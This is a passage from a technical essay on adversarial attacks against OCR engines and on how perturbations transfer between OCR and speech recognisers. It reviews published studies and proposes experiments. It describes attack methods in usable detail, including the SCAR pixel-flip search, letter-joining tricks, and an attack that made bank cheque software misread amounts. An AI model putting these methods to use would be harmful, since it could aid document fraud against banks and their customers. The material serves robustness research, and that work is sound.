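This rises from 0 to 1 around T, and w controls how gradual the rise is. With T = 128 and w = 10, the slope is about 0.018 at a brightness of 140 but only about 0.0000003 at 255. The optimiser would therefore work almost entirely on edge pixels, which also need the smallest change to flip. With w = 40, the slope at 140 is only about six times the slope at 255, so the optimiser would change white pixels too. An attacker could start with a gradual curve and make it steeper during the optimisation to bring the approximation closer to the real threshold.

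The distance penalty in Song and Shmatikov's objective would not rule out such an attack. Suppose the network at first gives the target text a probability of about two in a billion. The CTC loss is then about 20. With their setting of c = 20, reducing the loss almost to zero would offset a squared distance of about 400, or 400 flipped white pixels. A reader would notice the specks long before that, so what matters in practice is how few flips are enough, which the gradient calculation doesn't show.

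Song and Shmatikov write that they know of no universal technique guaranteed to protect image analysis models. They cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

### Attacks made only of black and white pixels

An attacker can also search for changes without using gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, by Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, describes one such method, SCAR, which starts from a black-and-white image and only flips pixels from one colour to the other. They developed it because small grey-level changes to a binary image are lost when the pixels are rounded back to black and white, which supports Song and Shmatikov's explanation for OCRopus. Larger steps don't help gradient-based attacks that alter every pixel, because a great many pixels then flip at once.

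SCAR needs only black-box access, but the engine has to report how confident it is in its output. The basic search works like this:

1. Flip one pixel, submit the image, and record how far the engine's confidence in the correct text falls.
2. Restore the pixel and repeat this for every other pixel.
3. Keep the flip that lowered the confidence most, and start again from the new image.
4. Stop when the engine outputs a different text or the number of flips reaches a limit.

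The basic search leaves visible specks and needs many queries. SCAR therefore flips only boundary pixels, those with at least one pixel of the opposite colour among their eight neighbours. The damage then looks like a slightly rough edge, although it usually takes more flips. To save queries, SCAR first tests the neighbours of the pixel it has just flipped and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round. If flipping one of these lowers the confidence by enough, SCAR keeps that flip without testing the rest.

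The limit on flips was a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. For a four-letter word with 120 ink pixels, this allows six flips.

For the Tesseract 4.1.1 experiment, the researchers drew 100 four-letter words in 15-point Arial. A single flip was enough for about half of them. SCAR turned 76 of the words into something else within the limit, changing "race" to "rate", "hail" to "fail", and "full" to "fall". The other 24, including "soft" and "okay", stayed the same. The researchers suggest that for some words even the closest other word differs by several letters, so no small change produces a valid result.

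Not every stray flip is harmful. When the researchers tested the pixels of the word "idle" one by one, most flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct word, which they give as the reason choosing pixels at random works badly. The few edge pixels that flip when OCRopus binarises a faint grey perturbation are probably no more effective than random ones. The optimiser chose those changes for their effect as grey values on Tesseract's network, without accounting for their effect as black or white pixels on another.

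Vulnerability to single flips isn't a necessary property of binary images either. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images with d pixels and m classes, there is a simple linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after

d/4 − √(2d · log m)/2

flips. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, this comes to about 165. In practice, the basic search fooled a neural network on 80% of handwritten digits of that size with at most seven flips. The proof covers only the most robust image in each class, which need not look like a digit at all, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that the number of flips an attacker needs depends heavily on the recogniser and the image, and that binarisation doesn't guarantee a high one.

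The researchers then attacked software that major US banks use to process cheques deposited by phone. This software binarises the cheque and reads the amount twice, with one model for the digits and another for the words. It flags the cheque if the two amounts differ, so an attacker has to make both models output the same wrong amount. The researchers first ran an untargeted attack on each model to see which wrong amounts became more likely. They then picked an amount that was plausible under both models and ran targeted attacks towards it. They succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), including one for $401 that the software read as $701.

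When the attack succeeded with both models at least 50% confident, it flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, and took about 1,600 queries to one model and 8,800 to the other. The attacker needs to deliver the altered pixels exactly, which is difficult with a printed cheque and a camera. The researchers suggest redirecting the phone's camera input to an image file, which they describe as easy on Android.

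None of these experiments tests transfer, because the researchers scored each altered image on the same model they had queried to make it. Even in the cheque attack, they altered the digits for one model and the words for the other, so no flipped pixel had to work on both. SCAR shows that an engine can be vulnerable when its input is purely black and white, but it doesn't show whether an image made for Tesseract would also fool OCRopus.

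Black-and-white adversarial images would make a useful test, because a threshold leaves pure black and pure white pixels unchanged. A faint grey perturbation made for Tesseract mostly disappears when OCRopus binarises the image, but a black-and-white perturbation made for OCRopus would remain in both engines, since Tesseract passes on the original pixels. An attacker who wants to fool both engines with one image therefore has good reason to use only black and white, even if the source engine accepts grey.

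Resizing could still remove an isolated speck. Suppose an engine halves a page's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, then applies a threshold of 128. A block with one black pixel and three white ones averages about 191, so the speck turns white. On the edge of a letter, where a block may already contain two black pixels, a third lowers the average from about 128 to about 64, which makes the block clearly black. The boundary pixels that SCAR prioritises because they are inconspicuous may therefore also be the most likely to survive a change of scale. If such a perturbation reached the OCRopus network intact and still failed, the cause would have to be in the recogniser.

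## From Tesseract 4 to GOCR and the older Tesseract: cutting out characters

Unlike Tesseract 4 and OCRopus, GOCR and the older Tesseract cut each line into characters and classify each one separately. Song and Shmatikov give this as the reason their images failed on both. The explanation is plausible, but both engines also apply a threshold before cutting the line, which may already have removed most of the perturbation.

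### How the older Tesseract reads a word

HP developed the first Tesseract between 1984 and 1994 and released the code in 2005. Smith (2007) assumes in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* that the input is already black and white. Smith's conference slides, *Tesseract OCR Engine* (2007), show that the engine first produces this black-and-white image by applying an adaptive threshold to the grey or colour page.

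The engine then traces the outline of every connected group of black pixels and combines nested outlines into "blobs", so the inner and outer outlines of an "o" form one blob. Two touching letters also form one blob, while a letter with a break in it forms two.

To find the lines of text, the engine sets aside any blob much smaller than the median height, since it is probably punctuation, an accent or noise. It fits lines through the remaining blobs, returns the small ones to their lines, and merges blobs that overlap horizontally by at least half. A speck that remains after thresholding can therefore be merged with the letter below it, as an accent would be.

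If the characters all have the same width, as in Courier, the engine then cuts each word into equal cells. In other fonts, it first classifies the blobs as they are. If the result for a word is poor, it takes the blob with the worst score and tries to cut it where the outline bends inwards, as it typically does where two letters join. It undoes any cut that doesn't improve the score. If the result is still poor when no possible cuts remain, a search procedure called the associator tries joining neighbouring pieces into characters, which can repair broken letters.

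The character classifier receives measurements of a character's outline, not its pixels. The engine approximates each outline with a polygon and divides it into short pieces of equal length, typically 50 to 100 per character. It records each piece's horizontal position, vertical position and angle. The stored prototype of a letter consists of 10 to 20 longer segments, and many short pieces can match the same segment. A quick table lookup produces a shortlist of possible characters, and a slower comparison picks the best match.

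Smith designed this method for damaged print. In his example, an "h" is broken where the arch meets the stem. One long prototype segment and five short pieces have no match, but everything else fits and the letter is still clearly an "h". He considered the classifier so tolerant of damage that he trained it only on undamaged characters, using 60,160 samples. In his slides, he adds that the polygon step removes noise along with some useful information. If an attack leaves a one-pixel bump on the edge of a letter, the bump might disappear in that step even if thresholding didn't remove it.

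Before matching, the engine also shifts and rescales each character according to the position and spread of its parts, so a stray speck can change the result. Suppose a letter's 100 ink pixels have a vertical standard deviation of 5 rows. If the engine counted every ink pixel equally, one extra pixel 15 rows above the centre would raise the standard deviation to about 5.2, and the whole rescaled letter would come out about 4% shorter. This moves every feature slightly. Tesseract 4's network never moves features this way, so an attack designed for it doesn't account for the change.

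The engine uses the dictionary when it compares possible readings of a word. For each reading, it adds up the characters' distances from their prototypes, weighted by outline length, and multiplies the total by a constant that depends on the type of string, such as a frequent word, another dictionary word or a number. It then picks the reading with the lowest result. Suppose a damaged "hire" scores 40 as "hire" and 39 as "bire". If the constant were 1 for dictionary words and 1.1 for other strings (Smith doesn't give the real values), "bire" would rise to 42.9 and the engine would output "hire". This helps against gibberish, but much less against Song and Shmatikov's antonyms, which are all dictionary words.

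Finally, the engine adapts to the page by using the words it reads well to train a second classifier, which uses the same features but learns the fonts of that document. The engine then makes another pass over the words it read poorly. Sporici's *Fuzzing Tesseract & Cloud Vision* (2019), a write-up of a student project, gives the example of an "h" that Tesseract first reads as "b" and corrects after reading a clearer "h". If an attacker alters one word on a long page, clean copies of the same letters elsewhere may therefore help the engine correct it.

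### GOCR's hand-written rules

GOCR is simpler. According to its README, it removes dust and "snow", finds the lines and characters, and then applies a separate hand-made procedure for each character, with no neural network. It then compares the characters it couldn't identify with those it could, and tries to divide any that overlap.

Jörg Schulenburg's 2002 documentation for GOCR explains the rules for a capital "A". The shape has an enclosed white area, a horizontal line near the centre and a gap between its feet, and it gets wider towards the bottom. One black pixel in the wrong place can make a rule of this kind fail abruptly by closing a gap it depends on, whereas a few unmatched pieces only worsen the score in Smith's classifier.

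GOCR chooses its threshold by Otsu's method but doesn't reduce the image strictly to black and white. It rescales the brightness so that the threshold lies at 160. Pixels that were close to the threshold stay close to it, and some routines take this into account. GOCR also reserves the lowest four bits of each pixel for its own use, which leaves only 16 brightness levels. A slight darkening of white paper would still make little difference.

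The dust filter deletes any cluster below a certain size, which GOCR normally sets automatically. It can therefore remove isolated specks, but it keeps a black pixel that touches a letter because that pixel is part of the letter's cluster.

By default, according to its manual page, GOCR treats a character as unknown and prints an underscore if it is less than 95% certain of it. This matters for interpreting the 2018 result because a perturbation could turn "hire" into "_ire", which would be a failed targeted attack but a successful untargeted one.

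GOCR may also have misread some of the clean images. Its README lists serif, italic and slanted fonts among the things that don't work. Of the 16 font styles in Song and Shmatikov's word experiment, only regular and bold Arial are neither serif nor italic. The README may describe an older version than the one they tried, but without knowing GOCR's accuracy on the clean words, we can't be sure that the perturbations caused its errors on the altered ones.

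### Turning "hire" into "fire" inside one box

To make Tesseract 4 read "hire" as "fire", Song and Shmatikov had to change only the first letter of the output, but they could perturb other parts of the image too. The network's output for that letter also depends on the rest of the line, so the optimiser can alter the "i", "r", "e" or the white space between them wherever this lowers the loss.

A character-based engine divides such a perturbation among four boxes. The pixels in the box of the "e" then affect how the engine classifies the "h" only indirectly, through the height of the line and the choice of word. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average perturbation could push about nine pure black or white pixels past mid-grey. If a third of the squared distance falls on the "h", it could push about three pixels there past mid-grey.

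Changing an "h" to an "f" by its shape takes much more, because the right leg has to go and the stem needs a hook and a crossbar. GOCR's documentation contains a drawing of an "n" 15 pixels high, whose right leg is similar to that of an "h". Below the arch, the leg has 39 black pixels. Pushing all of them past mid-grey requires an L2 distance of at least 6.2, about twice the average in the word experiment. If Song and Shmatikov measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1 instead, the figure is 3.1, which is about equal to the average even before the attacker draws the hook. An attacker could stop sooner, since "f" only has to become a better match than "h", but Smith's broken "h" suggests that removing a few pieces is not enough.

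Tesseract 4's network can be fooled without redrawing a letter's shape. Balkanski and colleagues made it read "hail" as "fail" by flipping a few pixels, and the altered letter presumably kept most of the outline of an "h". The older Tesseract would probably read such images correctly more often than Tesseract 4 does, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### Segmentation or binarisation?

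These reasons to expect a character-based engine to resist the 2018 images only matter if the perturbation reaches the stage where the engine cuts out characters. Song and Shmatikov mention binarisation as a cause only for OCRopus. But the older Tesseract and GOCR apply their thresholds before cutting out characters, so binarisation could explain why the images failed on all three engines.

Tesseract 4 is a good way to test this because it still includes the older engine. According to Tesseract's *Command Line Usage*, the option `--oem 1` selects the neural network and `--oem 0` selects the older engine. An experimenter could binarise an altered image once and give the same file to both engines.

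The data files that support the older engine come from a different collection than the most accurate network files, so the experimenter should first check that the grey image fools the network in the file being used. The saved image should also have one bit per pixel, because Tesseract still runs its own thresholding on an 8-bit file, according to its maintainer, Zdenko Podobny, in the mailing-list thread *Anyway to disable internal image preprocessing* (xian, 2020).

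If both engines read the clean, binarised word correctly, the results for the altered one would mean the following:

| Neural network | Older engine | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Binarisation is enough to stop the attack |
| Wrong | Correct | The perturbation survives the threshold, and the older engine resists it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The perturbation survives and transfers, at least as an untargeted attack |
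| Correct | Wrong | The few remaining changes disturb the older engine only |

For Song and Shmatikov's images, the result in the first row seems most likely, because their perturbations could push so few pixels across a threshold. That result would not settle what role segmentation plays. Testing that would require perturbations made only of black and white pixels, such as the one that turned "hail" into "fail", with the same number of randomly flipped pixels as a control.

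A result in the second row would still not show whether the cutting or the classifier was responsible. Lines set in Courier could help, because the older engine cuts fixed-width text into equal cells and skips its usual procedure for joined and broken letters. GOCR's switches could help in a similar way, since `-d 0` turns off the dust filter and `-m 16` stops the program from dividing overlapping characters. If an attack worked on GOCR only with the dust filter off, the filter would explain why it failed with the filter on.

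### Errors that begin with a bad cut

Character-based engines are not generally harder to fool than Tesseract 4's network, but they have weaknesses that the network lacks, and a perturbation tuned to the network is not designed to exploit them.

GOCR's documentation includes several drawings of letters that the program has trouble reading. In one, the serifs at the feet of an "n" touch, which closes the letter at the bottom, and GOCR can't identify it. The documentation marks three pixels as the cause. Darkening three white pixels just past mid-grey changes the image by an L2 distance of about 1.7, well within what Song and Shmatikov used. Later versions of GOCR look for touching serifs, so this change may no longer cause an error. In other drawings, the legs of an "m" are barely connected, an "r" runs into a "u", and GOCR mistakes two specks of dust near the top of a letter for the dot of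 an "i" or an umlaut.

The optimiser in the 2018 attack would produce such changes only by chance. It darkens a pixel between two letters if that lowers the loss of Tesseract 4's network, which doesn't cut letters apart. Making the pixel dark enough to join the letters increases the distance from the original image with no particular benefit.

An attacker targeting the older Tesseract would look for joins that produce a plausible word. Smith's slides list "rn" and "m" among the pairs that OCR engines typically confuse. If a few black pixels join the last two letters of "modern", the engine may read the new blob as an "m" and the word as "modem". The engine tries to cut a blob only when the word scores poorly, so it wouldn't try to cut this one if "modem" scored well. It could also use the misread word to train its adaptive classifier, which might then repeat the error further down the page.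 The attack is less promising with "corner", since "comer" is a rare word and a poor score would prompt the engine to try a cut.

Thresholding can also cause bad cuts. *Binarization free OCR for historical documents using LSTM networks* describes how it sometimes breaks or deforms characters, especially in old and noisy documents. A faint grey perturbation on a thin stroke could push enough pixels across the threshold to break the stroke. The older Tesseract handles broken letters well, but GOCR's rules may not. This is one way a character-based engine could misread an image that binarisation had made harmless to Tesseract 4.

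End-to-end engines still have to separate lines of text. Sporici exploited this with a search that needed only the engine's output. For small text, he placed high-contrast specks between the rows instead of over the letters, and he reports that this hid text from Tesseract 4.0 about as well as noise on the letters did. He gives no success rates for Tesseract, but the method shows that an attacker can disrupt segmentation without altering the letters.

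## From one line of text to another: context in recurrent recognisers

Binarisation and character cutting can both prevent a perturbation made for one engine from working on another. Song and Shmatikov also describe a failure that involves neither, in which a perturbation tuned to Tesseract 4 may stop working on that same engine when the surrounding text changes. They attribute this to the recurrent network, whose response to a letter depends on the rest of the line.

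### How the whole line affects each letter

A recurrent network goes through a line one column at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step:

hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at column t, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous column, and F is the same function at every column. Since hₜ₋₁ depends on xₜ₋₁ and hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start, hₜ depends on every column up to t.

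One such pass carries information only from left to right. In Tesseract 4, the first left-to-right layer feeds a layer that runs from right to left. If aₜ is the state of the first layer and bₜ the state of the second, then

aₜ = F₁(xₜ, aₜ₋₁)
bₜ = F₂(aₜ, bₜ₊₁)

The state bₜ depends on the first layer's states from column t to the end of the line, and the last of those states depends on every column. Therefore, after two layers, the features at each column depend on the whole line.

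A letter's influence usually fades with distance. If each step passed on 90% of a change in the state, about 35% would remain after 10 columns and 0.5% after 50. LSTM layers can retain information longer than simpler recurrent layers, but how long depends on the input.

A toy network shows how earlier columns can affect whether an attack works. Suppose the state is a single number, the update is hₜ = xₜ + 0.5 · hₜ₋₁, and the network outputs "e" if hₜ is above 1 and "i" otherwise. A clean "i" gives xₜ = 0.6, and the perturbation raises this to 0.8. If the earlier columns left a state of 0.5, the total rises from 0.85 to 1.05 and the output changes to "e". If they left a state of 0.1, the total rises only from 0.65 to 0.85 and the output stays "i", although the attacker changed the same pixels by the same amounts. The distance penalty in the 2018 attack makes such failures more likely, because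 it favours small perturbations that tend to push the total only slightly past the threshold. In a real network, F isn't linear, so the context can also change the size and direction of the perturbation's effect.

### Moving a perturbation to another word or document

In Song and Shmatikov's example, changing only the letters "in" in an image of "include" makes the engine read it as "exclude". The same changes to the first two letters of "internally" may not make the engine read "externally".

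If each word stands alone on its line, both lines start with the same margin and the same two letters, so the first layer's states at those columns are almost identical. The second layer's states differ because it reads from the right and has already passed over "clude" in one image and "ternally" in the other by the time it reaches the "n". In the middle of a sentence, the words to the left would differ as well.

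The example illustrates how such a transplant could fail, but Song and Shmatikov don't say how often this happens. They do write that pasting adversarial images of single characters into a line is ineffective against models of this kind.

Context may not be the only cause. Tesseract's pooling layer works in blocks of three by three pixels, so pasting a word one pixel further to the right changes which of its pixels are grouped together. Scaling can also differ between lines. The "y" in "internally" extends below the baseline, so if the engine crops a line to its ink before scaling it to the network's input height, every other letter comes out smaller than in "include". To measure the effect of context alone, an experimenter could leave the perturbed word in place and change only other words on the line, using replacements of the same height.

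Song and Shmatikov avoided the problem in whole documents by computing a new perturbation for each complete line. Tesseract passes each line to the network separately, so the text above and below doesn't affect how the line is read. An attacker could presumably reuse such a line in another document if Tesseract crops and scales it the same way. A single word copied from the line would lose its context.

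Attacking a word within a longer text didn't require a noticeably stronger perturbation than attacking a word on its own. In the film review experiments, the average L2 distance per changed word was 3.04 for Rotten Tomatoes and 3.25 for IMDB, compared with about 3 for single words. The comparison is rough because the words and settings differed, but it suggests that context makes a perturbation hard to reuse without making a new one much more visible. This is a minor inconvenience for an attacker who has the source engine and can rerun the optimisation for each line, but a bigger obstacle for someone who has only a finished image.

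### Would two copies of the same network share weaknesses?

If context within one network can break an attack, a second network with different parameters might break it too, even with identical preprocessing. In the notation g(P(x)), the two engines would share P and differ only in g. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for OCR, but researchers have tested it in speech recognition, where many systems use the same combination of recurrent layers and CTC. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the standard targeted attack on those systems, also has the same form as the attack on Tesseract.

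Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, with the same architecture, settings and training recordings. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting parameters. Each had a word error rate of about 8%, meaning that the wrong, missing and extra words added up to about 8% of the number of words spoken.

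The researchers chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They then ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with 11 target sentences, including "open the door" and "take a picture", which gave them 17,243 adversarial recordings. None made another copy output the target sentence, or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions. The number of recordings overstates the evidence a little, since several could come from successive steps of the same optimisation, but the attack still covered 1,078 combinations of recording and target.

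Abdullah and colleagues trained further copies with the same seed as well as the same data and settings, and again none of the recordings transferred. They attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, which add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, and over a long training run these differences can build up until two networks respond differently to the same perturbation. The researchers describe no control that removed this source of variation, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

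PGD can keep strengthening an attack after it has succeeded on the source model, but about 240,000 recordings made with PGD also failed to transfer.

Some attacks did transfer when the target was close to the correct text. A separate test used the source model's second choice as the target, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The attack transferred in 6.5% of cases with weak perturbations and 40% with strong ones. With the third choice as the target, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

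Song and Shmatikov's word pairs are closer to this second test, because "fire" differs from "hire" by one letter, whereas "open the door" may have nothing in common with the original recording. The transfer rate between two copies of Tesseract's network is probably above zero. But if it is low, few targeted images are likely to work on OCRopus, whose network differs from Tesseract's in far more than its seed. Binarisation may be enough to explain the failure on OCRopus, but the images could well have failed without it.

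### Recurrence, long outputs and large vocabularies

In a 2022 follow-up, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the parts of a speech recogniser that prevent targeted transfer. They first removed parts of DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate always stayed at zero, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that recognised only the spoken numbers one to nine.

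They trained five copies under identical conditions, attacked each one, and tested the results on the other four. Every attack had to reach a confidence above 0.99 on its source model. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time and retrained all five copies:

| Design | Attacks that produced the target on another copy |
|---|---|
| Original small recogniser | 42% |
| Learned sound features instead of a fixed formula | 60% |
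| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

Replacing the recurrent layer more than doubled the transfer rate, which supports Song and Shmatikov's suspicion that recurrent networks hinder transfer. But nearly all attacks transferred to the model with a single output label, which still had its recurrent layer, so recurrence alone doesn't prevent transfer. In this small model, recurrence reduced transfer when the attack also had to produce a whole sequence of characters correctly.

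Longer recordings may transfer less often largely because all the numbers must match exactly. If each number transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. Context between the numbers therefore probably explains little of the drop, although a real sentence, in which some words make others more likely, could behave differently.

The small recogniser is also a poor guide to the size of these effects in a full one. Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of wav2letter, a large speech recogniser without recurrent layers, and no targeted attack transferred between them. So in a large system, other factors can prevent transfer even without recurrence. The researchers suggest model size and output complexity, but they didn't vary either one gradually in a full-sized system.

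The result for handwritten digits is not the most relevant one for OCR, despite appearances, because no OCR engine processes a page the way this experiment processed its images. To fit the images into a speech recogniser, the researchers laid the rows of pixels end to end and treated them as a sound wave. This put vertically adjacent pixels far apart, and the recogniser then applied a formula designed for human hearing.

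### Fragile perturbations or different models?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute the conclusion that targeted attacks on speech recognisers hardly ever transfer. They argue that the earlier attacks produced weak perturbations that overfitted one DeepSpeech model, and that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than how similar the models are.

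To test this, they attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same kind of gradient method but added a noise model to make the perturbations more robust. They hid ten short commands in two-second song clips. Five of the commands transferred to other systems, including Microsoft's commercial speech service, although the researchers knew nothing about its internal design.

For "where is my car", 140 of 141 recordings worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech and 120 worked on Microsoft's service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 worked on Microsoft's service but none worked on the later DeepSpeech versions. If similarity between models were decisive, we would expect more of the "turn off the light" recordings to work on DeepSpeech than on Microsoft's service, so this result supports Chen and colleagues' view.

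However, their successes required loud perturbations, with roughly 6% to 40% of the original clip's energy. They also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's top five. This lenient rule can't explain the whole disagreement, because the 2020 study also checked its top ten lists and found no targets. The loudness may explain more of it. A stronger perturbation may contain recognisable pieces of the target phrase, just as an "h" with enough altered pixels becomes an "f". Any competent recogniser might then output the target, even if it doesn't share an unusual weakness with the source model.

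The two groups' results are compatible. Ordinary attacks rarely transfer between full-sized recognisers, but an attacker can sometimes succeed by deliberately making them robust. The 2020 study also found that stronger perturbations transfer better when the target is close. In the 2022 study, attacks on the version with learned sound features transferred less after more optimisation steps (65% after 50 steps, 57% after 500), which looks like overfitting. But with the fixed formula, the number of steps made no difference, so overfitting can't be the general explanation.

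Song and Shmatikov's images are ordinary attacks, except for the few they made to survive printing. An OCR attacker would also find it harder to copy Chen and colleagues' solution, because Tesseract rejects noisy images.

Chen and colleagues suspect that unnatural timing also hurts transfer between speech recognisers, because different models align sounds with letters differently. In some of their recordings, the recogniser had to find the word "weather" in about 120 milliseconds of sound, much less time than anyone needs to say it. OCR attackers can partly avoid this problem. When they turn "hire" into "fire", the letters already have roughly the right width and position.

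### Wrong text transfers more easily than chosen text

The 2020 and 2022 studies counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested both kinds of attack and found a large gap between them.

One speech recognition experiment used a recurrent CTC model and a second model with the same encoder, the part that turns sound into features, but a separate decoder that generates the text step by step. Untargeted perturbations made for the first model raised the second model's word error rate from about 5% to 121%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model may insert extra words. Targeted perturbations largely failed to transfer, and the second model's output still had a word error rate of 86% when measured against the attacker's sentence. The output was wrong almost everywhere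 but seldom matched what the attacker wanted. The same may have happened to some of the OCR images in 2018.

Olivier and Raj found an exception to the poor results for targeted attacks in Wav2Vec2, a family of speech models trained first on recordings without transcripts (self-supervised training) and then on a smaller transcribed set. When two of these models came from the same pretrained network, targeted perturbations made for one brought the other's output to within 48% word error of the attacker's sentence in one direction and 61% in the other. Perturbations made for a larger Wav2Vec2 model with a different architecture and starting parameters still transferred to some extent.

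*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) call theirs the first case they know of in which targeted attacks transferred between speech recognisers, although Chen and colleagues had already reported louder examples that transferred. Both papers also conclude that self-supervised models are unusually vulnerable. The zero transfer rate found in 2020 therefore does not hold for all speech recognisers.

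In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested untargeted transfer between newer models. They trained a network to generate three seconds of interference from what a speaker had said so far and a language model's prediction of the next words. The interference had at most 1% of the energy of the speech it covered. They trained the network against Wav2Vec2 and then tested its output on HuBERT, another self-supervised model that uses CTC. HuBERT's word error rate rose from about 2% to as much as 19%, compared with almost 36% for Wav2Vec2. When they trained against HuBERT and tested on Wav2Vec2, the highest rate was 12%.

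The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which uses an encoder and decoder instead of CTC. Its error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the usual 4%. Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations don't transfer between CTC models and sequence-to-sequence models, which generate each piece of text from the pieces before it.

That conclusion seems too broad. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, untargeted perturbations made for a recurrent CTC model raised the error rate of a sequence-to-sequence model from about 4% to 34%, although the two didn't share an encoder. Both models were trained on the same 960 hours of speech, while Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of varied recordings. Whisper also uses a different representation of sound as its input. Xie and colleagues mention both differences, and either could explain Whisper's resistance just as well as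 the decoder does.

Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are transformers, which connect distant parts of a recording directly instead of passing a state along as recurrent networks do. The 2026 results therefore provide evidence about CTC models in general, but not about the recurrent layers in Tesseract 4.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether one perturbation can work in many contexts, which is the speech equivalent of pasting the same noise into different lines of text. They optimised a single three-second perturbation and added it to every recording. Wav2Vec2's error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 18.5%, depending on where they inserted it, while white noise of the same strength changed the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. So context doesn't necessarily protect a model if the attacker optimises over many contexts in advance and accepts any wrong text. Song and Shmatikov's example is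 much harder, because a perturbation optimised for one word has to produce an exact target in another.

### What the speech results imply for OCR

Tesseract 4 shares its basic design with the recurrent speech recognisers, so the speech results give good reason to expect that two separately trained OCR networks would often read a targeted image differently, even with identical preprocessing. The results also suggest that some of those images would still cause errors in the network they weren't made for.

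The numbers for speech don't apply to OCR, partly because OCR input is cleaner. The rendered text in Tesseract's training data varies less than recordings of different voices in different rooms. This leaves the attacker less room to add noise, but it may also help the attacker, because two networks trained on similar fonts might learn more similar features than two speech recognisers do. No experiment has shown which effect is larger.

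OCR also has a larger alphabet. Tesseract's English network chooses among 111 outputs at each column, whereas Olivier and Raj's character-based speech models have 31. A disturbed letter can therefore be misread in more ways, which should help an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack should be harder because the attacker's chosen letter has more competitors. The small speech recogniser's transfer rate also fell when its vocabulary grew. That experiment varied the number of words, not characters, so it supports the expectation that a larger alphabet hinders targeted attacks but doesn't show by how much.

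An experimenter could settle much of this by training Tesseract's network several times on the same rendered lines with different random seeds, then testing images made for one copy on the others. Every copy would receive the same grey values. Counting exact antonyms separately from other errors would show how much transfer fails because of the recogniser alone.

Adversarial images may transfer better between engines that share some of their training. Abdullah and colleagues noted in 2020 that adversarial songs made for Kaldi, an open-source speech system, had worked on the commercial recogniser iFlytek but not on DeepSpeech. They suspected that iFlytek's developers had started from the same trained Kaldi model and adjusted it. The Wav2Vec2 results are consistent with this. If a company builds its OCR engine by retraining Tesseract's published network on its own documents, an image made for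 Tesseract may have a better chance of working there than on an engine trained from scratch, provided the company's preprocessing doesn't remove the perturbation.

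## From a Chinese-language recogniser to Tesseract: wrong text transfers, chosen text mostly does not

Song and Shmatikov tested images made for Tesseract 4 on other engines. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) made adversarial images for a Chinese-language recogniser and tested them on Tesseract. Tesseract misread most of them, but it output the attackers' chosen text for only about a fifth.

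### The source model and the attack

The source model combines DenseNet, a convolutional network, with CTC. It recognises 5,989 characters, including Chinese characters, English letters, digits and punctuation. Its training data came from 3.64 million line images that a program rendered from Chinese news text in varying fonts, sizes and degrees of blur. The model read 98.3% of the validation images correctly. Chen and Xu describe no recurrent layer, so the model probably differs from Tesseract 4's network in its basic design as well as in its parameters.

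Chen and Xu looked for target sentences whose meaning could be reversed by changing a single character. They collected 691 pairs of characters with opposite meanings and similar shapes, then searched the 1988 issues of the newspaper *People's Daily* for sentences containing a character from one of the pairs. They kept 158 sentences that stayed grammatical when that character was replaced with its opposite. One example turns "drive on the left" into "drive on the right" by changing one of its four characters.

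The attack is the momentum iterative method (MIM). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the CTC loss on the target sentence and adds it to a running total of earlier gradients:

g_new = μ · g_old + gradient / (size of the gradient)

The attacker then changes each pixel by a small fixed amount, using the running total to choose the direction that should lower the loss. The constant μ sets how much earlier steps count towards that total. Including them keeps the attack from swinging back and forth between steps, and Chen and Xu cite earlier work in which it also made perturbations transfer better.

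The attack may change each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 levels on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. It takes up to 1,000 steps of 0.0002 each and stops as soon as the source model outputs the target sentence. A successful image therefore carries only as much noise as it took to fool the source model, while an image on which the attack fails goes through all 1,000 steps.

With this limit, white paper can darken only to 204 and solid ink can lighten only to 51, so thresholding the image at 128 would undo both changes. The experiment therefore depends on Tesseract passing grey pixels to its network.

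### Results on both engines

Faint noise is easy to see on white paper, so Chen and Xu also tried hiding it in a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. In some variants, the attack could change only the pixels inside the watermark's outline, at the centre of the line. Another variant confined the changes to the edges of the letters, where they look like a printing defect. The results, in per cent of the 158 images, were:

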